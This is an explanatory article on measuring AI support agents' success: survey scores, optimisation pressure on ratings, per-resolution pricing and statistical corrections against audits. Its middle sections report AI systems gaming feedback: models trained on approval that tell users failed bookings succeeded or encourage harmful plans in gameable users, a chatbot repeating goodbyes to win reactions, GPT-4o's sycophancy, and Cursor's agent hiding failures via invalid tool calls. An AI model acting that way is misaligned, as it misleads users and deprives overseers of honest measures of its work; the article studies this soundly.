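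The Norwegian correlations are less informative than they look because each industry had only three to five firms. Even the large differences in the table weren't statistically significant, and the 0.99 correlation for satisfaction among furniture firms is too weak a basis for running a business by satisfaction ratings. The question also differed from Reichheld's. It asked, on a scale of 1 to 10, whether people would recommend the firm if a friend or business contact wanted their advice, which someone might readily do without ever bringing the firm up themselves. MeasuringU concludes that the study is too small to justify dismissing the recommendation score, but that it does contradict the claim that satisfaction fails to predict growth.

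Morgan and Rego (2006), in *The Value of Different Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Metrics*, found that average satisfaction was the best predictor of business performance in American data from 1994 to 2000. This is good evidence for satisfaction as a predictor, but weak evidence about Reichheld's recommendation question, because their survey didn't include it. They estimated the number of promoters from questions about whether people had discussed the company with anyone or complained about it.

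In *The Net Promoter Score (NPS) Fails to Predict Revenue Growth*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) used the original question and scale. From surveys of American adults between 2006 and 2015, they calculated 53 scores for 30 companies and compared them with six measures of revenue growth, allowing for industry and year. The score had no detectable relationship with five of the measures and a weak one with the sixth (p = 0.10). It still did not reliably predict growth when they changed the cut-offs or used the full 0-to-10 answers. Satisfaction did not predict growth any better.

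The title slightly overstates the evidence. Three of the five surveys took place in 2008 and 2009, when many companies were losing money in the recession, and a modest relationship could easily go undetected in 53 observations. Lundmark and colleagues argue that the sample should be large enough because Reichheld seems to have analysed only about 50 companies. That argument holds only if the true relationship is as strong as Reichheld reported.

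Another question, which asked how many times people had recommended a company in the past, did slightly better. The answers had a weak positive relationship with three of the six growth measures. Lundmark and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, though it makes sense that reports of what people have done would predict more than guesses about what they might do.

Many people who study recommendation scores have a commercial interest in them. MeasuringU found five studies that compared the scores with later results. A competitor of Satmetrix wrote two of them, and a third came from a book with connections to Satmetrix. Results from people who sell the measure or a rival one deserve extra caution, as with student ratings of teachers.

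### Which customers stay

Company growth is hard to predict from any survey question because it also depends on advertising, new products, mergers and much else. De Haan and colleagues chose an easier outcome to predict, whether the same customers were still with the company two years later. Their first survey, in 2010, collected 8,924 evaluations of 93 Dutch firms in 18 industries. In 2012 they asked the respondents whether they were still customers and got answers for 1,375 of those evaluations. In 27% of these, the customer had left.

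| Measure in 2010 | Correlation with staying |
|---|---|
| Share giving the top two satisfaction ratings | 0.184 |
| Net promoter score | 0.170 |
| Average recommendation answer | 0.159 |
| Average satisfaction | 0.151 |

Both questions predicted who would stay, but only weakly, and the differences between them are too small to matter. The score's correlation of 0.170 means it explained about 3% of the variation in whether customers stayed (0.170² = 0.029).

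A weak predictor can still help a company decide whom to contact. De Haan and colleagues built a model on part of their data and tested it on the rest. Among the tenth of customers the model ranked most likely to leave, departures were 2.2 times as common as average when the model included the net promoter score, 1.8 times with the top two satisfaction ratings, and 1.4 times with only basic facts such as age and length of relationship. Across all customers, satisfaction was better at separating those who would stay from those who would leave.

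The best measure also varied by industry. For example, satisfaction did best for airlines, and the net promoter score did best for holiday parks. But each industry had only 51 to 135 observations, so chance could explain many of these differences.

The results call for some care because customers themselves reported whether they had stayed, which is easy to say for an energy contract but harder for a supermarket. People who gave higher recommendation scores in 2010 were also more likely to answer in 2012, though the researchers modelled who replied and found no significant bias in the retention results.

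Airbnb ran a similar test on bookings. According to Dawes, guests who gave high scores were more likely to book again, but adding the score to other information about them didn't significantly improve the company's predictions. Promoters' referral rate was only 4% higher than detractors'. If that is typical, the score's main problem is that saying you would recommend something is quite different from doing it.

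### Buyers and everyone else

Baehre and colleagues (2022) reported more favourable results for US athletic-wear brands. They found that recommendation scores predicted a brand's sales one quarter ahead when the survey included non-customers as well as customers.

Dawes suspects that this wider score partly measured how well people knew the brand. People who have never heard of a brand can't honestly say they are likely to recommend it, so they give a low answer and count as detractors. Suppose half the public knows a brand, and of those people 40% are promoters and 20% are detractors. If everyone who doesn't know the brand answers 0, the score among the whole public is −40. If an advertising campaign then raises awareness to 60%, and the newly aware people have the same mix of opinions, the score rises to −28. Sales might well rise too, although nobody who already knew the brand likes it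 any better.

Lundmark and colleagues also tried including people who weren't customers, and their predictions stayed about as strong or got weaker. The two studies aren't easy to compare, because Baehre and colleagues predicted the next quarter's sales for brands in one industry, while Lundmark and colleagues predicted the yearly revenue of large companies in eight. A new advertising campaign could plausibly affect a brand's quarterly sales but barely change a large company's yearly revenue.

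A company can't reproduce Baehre and colleagues' sample by surveying people who have just used its AI agent, because almost all of them already know the company and most have bought something from it.

### Reichheld's revision

Reichheld still defends the score but no longer relies on it alone. Harvard Business Review's *Net Promoter 3.0* (2021), which introduces an article by Reichheld and two colleagues, reports that two-thirds of the Fortune 1000 use the score. It also reports that 11 public companies Reichheld had earlier singled out as leaders in the approach had a median shareholder return over a decade that was five times the American median.

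The shareholder returns are impressive, but Reichheld chose the companies, and returns aren't the same as growth. We also don't know whether 11 companies with excellent satisfaction scores would have done as well.

According to the article, some firms publish scores without disclosing whom they surveyed, how many people answered or whether a particular transaction prompted the survey, and some staff plead for a 10. The article calls the results "vanity statistics" and proposes a second measure, "earned growth", as a remedy. Forrester's *Earned Growth* defines this as revenue growth from returning customers and the people they refer.

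Suppose a shop had sales of $100,000 last year. This year the same customers spend $95,000, people they referred spend $10,000, and people who came through advertising spend $15,000. Sales grew by 20%, but earned growth, which leaves out the customers who came through advertising, is 5%. This measure is based on what customers actually spent, so it includes those who never answer surveys. Ordinary accounts don't show which new customers came through a referral, so the shop still has to find that out.

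### After one task by an agent

Dawes distinguishes between asking the recommendation question in a relationship survey, which covers a customer's whole experience of a company, and in a transactional survey, which follows a single event such as a call to customer service. A survey at the end of a chat with an AI agent is transactional, but the usual wording of the question still asks about the company. Lundmark and colleagues point out that the question doesn't make clear whether people should judge the whole company or one part of it.

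After a correct refund, Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, could answer 9 because the shop is cheap, or 4 because it allows only one return or exchange per order. Davis could also be perfectly happy but answer 5, a detractor's score, because water bottles rarely come up in conversation.

These other influences can easily be larger than the agent's. Dawes quotes industry averages of 62 for American department stores, 40 for hotels and 13 for health insurers. If one vendor's agent works mostly for department stores and another's mostly for insurers, the first vendor's customers could have scores almost 50 points higher even if the agents are equally good. De Haan and colleagues found that industries with higher scores didn't keep significantly more of their customers, so comparing scores across industries doesn't predict loyalty either.

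The agent's effect on the score may also be too small to detect. If an update raises an agent's failure rate from 20% to 30%, and one in five of the newly disappointed customers drops from promoter to detractor, then 2% of all customers switch and the score falls by 4 points. With 400 answers before the update and 400 after, a change of less than about 11 points could be due to chance. The company would need roughly 2,900 answers in each period to detect a 4-point fall.

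De Haan and colleagues also asked people who had contacted a company how much effort it had taken to get their specific request handled. Of all the measures, this one predicted retention worst, even among the 282 customers who had made a request. Those customers' answers about recommending the company predicted retention better.

This is a reason not to judge a measure of task success by whether it predicts loyalty. It does not justify asking AI agents' users about recommending instead of about the task. Customers stay for low prices or because switching is a nuisance, and one badly handled request may not change that. Users' answers about the task could show a company exactly which refunds went wrong and still be useless for predicting who will leave.

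None of these studies compared recommendation scores with task success. The closest measure they compared them with was satisfaction, and the correlation was moderate. In the Dutch data, the net promoter score had a correlation of 0.34 with average satisfaction and 0.45 with the top two ratings. We can't infer the correlation with task success from these figures. If recommendation and satisfaction correlate at 0.45, and satisfaction and task success also correlate at 0.45, the correlation between recommendation and task success could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.

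The score is more useful for following one company over time, since its industry stays the same and its prices and policies may change slowly. Dawes cites a study by Fiserova and colleagues in which higher scores were associated with faster sales growth among the branches of a British furniture retailer. A sudden drop after a new version of an agent is released would be worth investigating, though a price rise that week could also explain it.

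A company can rule that out by randomly assigning customers to the old or the new version during the same weeks, as Stoianov and colleagues did with their support agents. If both groups are equally likely to answer, a large enough difference in scores would show which version makes customers more willing to recommend the company, but it would not show which version completes more tasks.

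## What happens when the rating becomes the target

Companies train agents on user ratings, compare ratings to choose which version to release, and sometimes charge by the number of successes they count. Each use gives someone a reason to raise the ratings or the success count, and completing more tasks is only one way to do that.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems, cites what is now called Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control things. Agents that complete more tasks tend to get higher ratings, and that pattern could break down if the ratings become the target.

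### The best-rated of many versions

Suppose a company tests many versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest average rating on a scale from 0 to 100. For each version,

rating = task success + pleasantness + noise

where each term is the number of points it contributes, and noise is the luck of which users happened to answer. Assume that the three vary independently and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 3 points for success, 6 for pleasantness and 2 for noise. Pleasantness varies most because it is cheap to produce. A developer can write a warmer closing message in an afternoon, while getting the agent to split a refund between two cards may take weeks.

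On average, the share of the winner's lead that comes from task success is

Var(success) ÷ (Var(success) + Var(pleasantness) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here it is 9 ÷ 49, or 18%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained to maximise an imperfect score, gives the same formula with everything except true quality treated as noise.

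The highest-rated of ten versions will typically beat the average version by about 11 points, of which 2 come from success, 8 from pleasantness and 1 from noise. The highest-rated of a thousand will lead by about 23 points, of which only 4 come from success. Surveying new users about the winner would remove the noise but not the gain from pleasantness, because they would find it just as pleasant.

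Success's share of the winner's lead also shrinks over time. Once developers have fixed the easy faults, the success rates of new versions may have a standard deviation of only 1 point. Success then accounts for 2% of the lead and pleasantness for 88%.

In this model, the version with the highest rating still completes more tasks than the average version. Choosing by rating would lower task success only if pleasant versions tended to do worse work. With the original numbers, this would happen if the correlation between pleasantness and success were below −0.5. Such a correlation might arise if users dislike confirmation questions that prevent mistakes.

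Optimizing for a rating can do more damage when extreme gaps between the rating and actual success are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the gap between a measure and a goal follows a normal distribution, their correlation fades very slowly as someone pushes the measure higher. When very large gaps are much more common, as in a power law, the correlation can turn negative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and find that this doesn't change the nature of the effect when extremes are rare. An agent that announces success whatever happened is a worrying extreme because it could earn high ratings for no work.

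### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a company relying too much on user approval. OpenAI later withdrew it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

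The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their responses with everyone else's. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because the model had also been trained on thumbs ratings, OpenAI was partly testing it with the same kind of feedback used to train it.

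Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It launched the model despite the testers' impressions because users in the A/B tests had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

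OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift worse. That assessment doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The case is better evidence of the A/B test's limits, because the test missed a problem that became obvious within days of the full launch.

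In a first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account added several changes to how it approves models:

- It would test for sycophancy before a launch.
- It would block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if A/B tests looked good.
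- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

Neither account includes a promise to stop training on thumbs ratings, and the fuller one describes them as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Flattery should do less to raise long-term satisfaction, and measuring satisfaction later gives an agent's users time to discover problems such as a missing refund, although users who never discover the failure will stay satisfied.

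### A booking that never happened

OpenAI's case concerns tone, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested in the laboratory whether training on approval could also teach a model to misreport its work (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave feedback, which the researchers converted into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They trained the model on these labels, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

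In one setting, users asked a model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. Over several rounds of training, the model increasingly told them that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it cast doubt on the trip or carried on as if it hadn't tried to book. Because every booking failed, any rise in approval came from what the model told users.

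In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them all. Real users wouldn't all do that, so the researchers made only some of them "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

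The researchers then filtered the training data, using GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to reject conversations it considered harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who changes their mind may still be satisfied, and checking for false claims would not reveal the problem.

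Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped less. Even when they made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies to would-be drug users. They did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer. Without them, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on these tests as the original model.

The experiment showed that training can produce this behaviour, but it did not estimate how often that happens. The researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour, and no user in the booking conversations later discovered that they had no ticket. The models were also small, though larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

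### Trained on real reactions

Later work tested similar training on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can leave on messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used its score as one of three rewards, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts each:

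| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model apparently learned this pattern in training. When a user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye again and again.

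Han and colleagues had good reasons to trust the Love reaction. Users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. For ten earlier versions that Meta hadn't trained on Love reactions, the predictor's scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in those reactions. Love reactions and helpfulness were also generally correlated. Yet helpfulness fell as the training put more weight on Love reactions, because optimizing more for one reward meant optimizing less for the others. The predictor was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

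The helpfulness score came from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, so it doesn't measure task success. But the "bye" habit might be even more rewarding for a support agent, because under the rules that count silence as a resolution, getting customers to leave sooner raises the agent's resolution rate.

An unusually high score can be a warning. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot. Its developers used a model of people's preferences both to train the chatbot and to compare versions. On conversations from real users, this model rated the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On the developers' internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a live test, a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers now aim for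 about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a danger sign.

The best counterexample comes from coding. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' responses, sometimes releasing a new version after five hours. They argue that fooling real users who are trying to get work done is harder than gaming a simulated test, and that each trick the agent discovers becomes a bug report. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

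Cursor's agent found two ways to avoid penalties during training. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. This kept its failures out of the training data, much as nonresponse can keep failures out of a survey. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected both rewards, but it noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code, not because users objected.

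Cursor's results show that training on user behaviour can work when the behaviour is close to the outcome. Programmers have usually had a chance to run an edit before they decide to keep it. A customer's thanks for a refund are weaker evidence of success because the customer hasn't yet received the money.

### When people inflate the score

People can also raise a score without training an agent. Reichheld and his colleagues have complained of staff who plead with customers for a 10. Because the net promoter score jumps when customers move from 8 to 9, a little pleading can raise it even if the service hasn't changed.

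Customers may rate generously even when nobody asks them to. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers had risen substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Sellers might have improved, but an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas and Horton), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards. At that share, if an average rating rose from 4.0 to 4.6, at least 0.2 points of the increase would come from lower standards.

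Filippas and colleagues attribute rating inflation to raters' reluctance to harm the person they are rating. Once most people give five stars, a seller can lose business over a four-star rating, so considerate buyers give five and push the average up further. The earlier paper tested this explanation when the marketplace introduced a new kind of feedback. Raters were candid while the feedback was private, but scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public.

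This pressure is probably weaker for AI agents, because most chat surveys are private and few customers worry about what a low rating will do to a program. The pressure could return if customers think they are talking to a person, or if the survey covers a conversation that an employee finished. An agent's satisfaction score may be lower than the staff's partly because customers rate software more honestly.

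### Paid per resolution

Vendors have a more direct interest in the count. Fin charges $0.99 for each resolution, on top of a $49 monthly plan that includes the first 50. It applies the charge if the customer doesn't reply for 24 hours after the agent's last answer, but cancels it if the customer returns to the same conversation. Zendesk (2025) also charges per resolution, and in January 2026 it began automatically billing some customers with longer contracts for resolutions beyond their allowance.

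According to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra agrees with each client in advance on what counts as an outcome, and in most cases charges nothing if the agent passes the conversation to a person. In *Is Bret Taylor’s Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?*, Morgan reports that Salesforce now also charges per resolution for its Help Agent, and asks who decides whether a result was good enough to justify the charge.

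In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, 100 customers confirmed that the agent had helped and 700 left without saying whether it had. At Fin's prices, the shop would pay about $792 for the month, including $693 for the customers who didn't say. If the agent had failed 280 of those customers, about $277 of the bill would be for failures, minus refunds for any who returned to the same conversation.

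A vendor can raise its published success rate, r = a·p + b·(1 − p), without completing more tasks. Suppose the agent completes 60% of its tasks (p), and the vendor counts 90% of the successes (a) and 40% of the failures (b) as resolved. Completing one more task in every 100 raises the billed rate by half a point, and so does raising b from 40% to 41.25%. A small change in wording might raise b that much, such as a closing message that makes customers less likely to ask for a person. A vendor that keeps whichever version produces more resolutions will keep some that work this way, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

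The rate also matters to a vendor's reputation. When Salesforce (2026) announced that it would buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, it praised the "industry-leading resolution rates" of Fin's model.

Vendors reply that payment per resolution also penalizes failure. Intercom argues that this pricing ties its revenue to Fin's performance, and Sierra says that it aligns the vendor's incentives with the client's. They have a point, because a vendor that charges per conversation earns the same whether the agent succeeds or fails, while one that charges per resolution earns more when its agent does better, as long as successes are more likely than failures to be counted as resolutions. A client that finds bad resolutions on its bill can also complain or leave.

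Vendors do accept some risk. Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a new customer who isn't completely satisfied can get a refund of up to $1 million within 90 days, after at least 250 paid conversations. The customer doesn't have to prove anything, so this is good evidence that Intercom expects most customers to be satisfied. Intercom also offers to pay $1 million to very large customers in a special programme if their resolution rate stays below 65%. That promise is less reassuring, since a rate that counts users' silence as a resolution can reach 65% without the agent solving 65% of problems.

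Larger clients are probably more likely to audit their bills. The Fin customer who reviewed 16 resolutions and rejected 9 would have saved about $9 at the current price, which hardly justifies the time. A company with 250,000 conversations a month and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month at list price, so checking a random sample of 200 would be well worth it. The guarantees show that vendors have something to lose, but they don't show how often clients find wrongly billed failures or whether inflated rates drive clients away.

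### The same survey, before and after

Suppose a company checks its survey and finds that users report success on 90% of completed tasks and 40% of failed ones. If users report success on 76% of all tasks, the true success rate is 72%. The company then trains the agent on those survey answers, and the new version describes its failures so smoothly that users report success on 60% of them. With the same questions and users, a reported 76% now means a true rate of only 53%, but the company would still calculate 72% if it relied on its earlier check.

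User ratings become less reliable as a measure of success the more a developer optimizes for them. Choosing the better-rated of two versions leaves little room for an agent to score well by being pleasant rather than by completing tasks. Choosing among hundreds leaves more room, and training on the ratings leaves the most, because the agent can find ways to please users that no developer thought of. A vendor that charges by the success rate also has a reason to write generous rules for what counts as a success. A buyer comparing two agents with the same score should therefore ask whether either vendor trained its agent on that score, used it to choose the version on sale, or charges by it, and should trust the score less if the vendor did any of these.

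## The case for checking ratings against outcomes

People who favor checking ratings against outcomes would still survey users, because complaints are informative and satisfaction is worth measuring. But they would publish a success rate only after someone with no stake in the result had checked a random sample of tasks, perhaps 200 out of 10,000, without relying on the users' opinions.

The sample has to come from all tasks, including those nobody rated. Checking only rated tasks would show how often the ratings are wrong but not how often unrated tasks succeed, and checking only complaints would turn up mostly failures.

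### Missing answers

The agent from the nonresponse example handled 10,000 tasks and got 480 survey answers, 360 of them favourable. Even if every answer is correct, the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 98.8%. The low figure assumes it failed all 9,520 users who didn't answer (360 ÷ 10,000), and the high figure assumes it succeeded with all of them (9,880 ÷ 10,000). The width of this range always equals the nonresponse rate, here 95.2 percentage points, so it would be the same for a million tasks with the same response rate.

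Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who didn't answer. If the company assumes that successful users were between half and twice as likely to answer as unsuccessful ones, the true rate is between 60% and 86%. Publishing 75% as the success rate assumes that both groups were equally likely to answer.

One remedy is **reweighting**, which gives more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. Suppose half the tasks came from regular customers and half from new ones. Regular customers sent 420 answers, 80% of them favourable, and new customers sent 60, 40% of them favourable. Counting every answer equally gives a success rate of 75%. Since each group accounts for half the tasks, the reweighted rate is the average of 80% and 40%, which is 60%.

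Weighting by group works if, within each group, the people who answered had the same success rate as those who didn't. The National Research Council gives the example of an adult education survey in which women responded more than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem. Weighting can't fix surveys about volunteering, because within each demographic group, volunteers are more willing to respond than other people.

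A company that runs an agent knows more about its nonrespondents than most pollsters know about theirs. For every task, it has a record of how long the conversation lasted, which tools the agent called and whether any of the calls failed. Weighting the ratings by these facts should remove more of the bias than weighting by age or sex. But it won't help if, among users with similar conversations, the satisfied ones are more likely to give a rating.

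The other remedy is to pick a random sample of the people who didn't answer and pursue them with phone calls, reminders or payment. Suppose the company picks 300 of the 9,520, reaches 270, and 160 report success. The overall success rate is then between 54%, if the 30 it couldn't reach all had failures, and 64%, if they all had successes, plus or minus sampling error. If the company reached only 60 of the 300, the range would be 76 points wide. To narrow the range further, the company would have to assume that the people it couldn't reach are like those it did.

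Follow-up therefore needs a much weaker assumption than reweighting, but only if nearly everyone in the sample replies. Getting that many replies is expensive, but the company may be able to afford it here because it needs to ask only a few hundred people one question.

### Wrong answers

Neither remedy helps if users are mistaken about what the agent did. Doctors have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and explained how to adjust it. Their correction is the earlier formula for a published rate, r = a·p + b·(1 − p), solved for the true success rate:

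p = (r − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose 75% of users report success, and an audit shows that users report success for 90% of completed tasks and 40% of failed ones. The true success rate is then (0.75 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.70, or 70%. The 75% has to be the rate among all users, so the company must deal with missing answers before it applies the correction.

The survey overstates success in this example, but it can also understate it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to LLM judges and shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. With the values above, a survey overstates success for agents that complete fewer than 80% of their tasks and understates it for agents that complete more. If the agent improved from 70% to 95%, the survey would show a smaller rise, from 75% to 87.5%.

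The correction fails when users rate failures and successes alike, because the formula divides by a − b, which is then zero. In the GAUGE study, human raters were satisfied with 26.6% of successful conversations and 26.7% of failed ones. A company that used those shares to correct a satisfaction rate of 30% would get a corrected success rate of about −1,800%. Even when a − b is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the survey result becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

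If a and b stay the same, the company can reuse them when the success rate changes. Suppose it measured them in March, and by June the share of users reporting success has fallen from 75% to 65%. The correction gives a true rate of 50%. Subtracting the 5 points by which the survey overstated success in March would give 60%.

Reusing the values for a different agent is riskier. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark two models' answers to exam questions in mathematics and biology. In biology, one judge's value of a − b was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, and a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring a − b separately for each model and reporting the values with the corrected result. The same advice makes sense for user surveys whenever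 a new version of an agent comes out.

### Combining many ratings with a few checks

A company that has just checked a random sample of tasks can use a simpler method, prediction-powered inference. It combines a cheap score for every task with an outcome check on a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for an average:

success rate = average score of all tasks − average of (score − outcome) in the checked tasks

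The outcome is 1 if the check finds that the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how much users' ratings overstate success.

Suppose a rule that counts silence as a yes marks 80% of 10,000 conversations as resolved. The company checks 200 of them at random. The rule had marked 164 of these (82%) as resolved, but the agent had completed the task in only 124 (62%). The rule overstated success by 20 points in this sample, so the estimate is 80 − 20 = 60%. This is lower than the 62% from the checks alone because the sample happened to include slightly too many conversations marked as resolved.

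This method also handles missing answers. The company could score a yes as 1, a no as 0 and silence as 0.6, and the estimate would be right on average even if 0.6 were a bad guess. That holds only if the checked tasks are a random sample of the tasks the company is reporting on. The scores also must not depend on the results of the checks, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. If a company tunes an LLM judge on its 200 audited conversations, it needs to audit a new sample to estimate the success rate.

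Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already had this estimator for averages, under the name "difference estimator". Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (score − outcome) ÷ n + variance of score ÷ N)

where n is the number of checked tasks and N is the number with only a score. If the scores are usually right, score − outcome is nearly always zero and the margin is small. If they are poor, they can make the estimate less precise than the checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the scores a weight, λ:

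success rate = success rate in the checked tasks + λ × (average score of all tasks − average score of the checked tasks)

With λ = 0 the company uses only its checks, and with λ = 1 it uses the original method. The data determine the best value in between.

The table shows the margins for an agent that completes 70% of 10,000 tasks, 200 of which the company checks. The values of a and b are invented.

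| Cheap score for every task | a | b | Margin, original method | Margin, weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, checks only | – | – | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
| User ratings | 0.90 | 0.40 | 6.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Ratings unrelated to success | 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |
| An accurate LLM judge | 0.95 | 0.10 | 3.6 points | 3.5 points |

User ratings add surprisingly little here, even though the second row assumes that every user answers. If only 5% did, the ratings would hardly narrow the margin. An accurate judge helps much more, making 200 checks about as informative as 600. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of checks a study needs. Uninformative scores don't change that number.

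The Rogan-Gladen correction would do worse with the user ratings in the second row and the same 200 checks. Its margin would be about 10 points, wider than if the company had ignored the ratings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Rogan-Gladen is mainly useful when the company has no fresh checks but has good reason to think that a and b haven't changed.

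Researchers increasingly use these methods to evaluate AI systems, usually with LLM judges supplying the easy-to-collect scores. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applied the weighted version to web agents. The study used 300 tasks that both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had attempted, and LLM judges scored every run. It repeatedly drew 50 tasks at random and used experts' verdicts on both agents' runs to estimate the difference in success rates.

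Adding the judges' scores reduced the mean squared error by 17–37% compared with using the 50 pairs of verdicts alone, equivalent to checking 60 to 79 pairs. The researchers could confidently identify the better agent in 48–62% of the draws, up from 41%. That is a useful gain, but 50 pairs were often still too few to detect Claude's lead, which was almost 11 points by the experts' verdicts.

The study also shows that correcting each agent's rate separately can make a comparison between agents less accurate. In one case, the judge's scores put both agents about 6 points too low, so the difference between them was off by only 0.7 points. After a Rogan-Gladen correction, both rates were closer to the truth, but one was too low and the other too high, so the difference was off by 6.9 points. A company comparing two agents should estimate the difference directly.

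### Choosing an outcome check

All these corrections assume the outcome check is right. In the web-agent study, Claude led Qwen by 10.7 points according to the experts but by only 0.7 according to the benchmark's automatic checks. No statistical method can determine which gap is real. The table compares the checks a company might use, along with the satisfaction scores that some vendors' software predicts from transcripts.

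| Check | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| System records | Engineering work for each kind of task, then almost nothing | Wishes the user never wrote down, unexpected but valid solutions, work that leaves no record |
| Expert audit | Minutes or hours of skilled work per task | Private preferences, failures that appear later |
| Repeat contact | Almost nothing, but results take days | People who give up, unnoticed mistakes, returns through another channel |
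| LLM judge that sees the agent's actions | Cents per conversation | Mistakes the model can't spot, small differences between agents |
| Machine-scored satisfaction | Usually cents per conversation | Whether the agent completed the task |

System records are the obvious way to check a refund. The order database shows which item Mei Davis returned and which card got the money, whether or not she answers the survey. A vendor that serves thousands of businesses may have no access to their databases, so the shop is often better placed to do this check. But the database can't show that Davis wanted something else, so someone should read the conversation when the record conflicts with what the customer reports.

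**Expert audits** suit code, letters and advice, where the record shows that the agent produced something but not whether it was good. If each review takes five minutes, 200 reviews take about 17 hours. Reviewers shouldn't know the user's rating or which version of the agent did the work. Having two reviewers check some of the same tasks would show how much the result depends on the reviewer.

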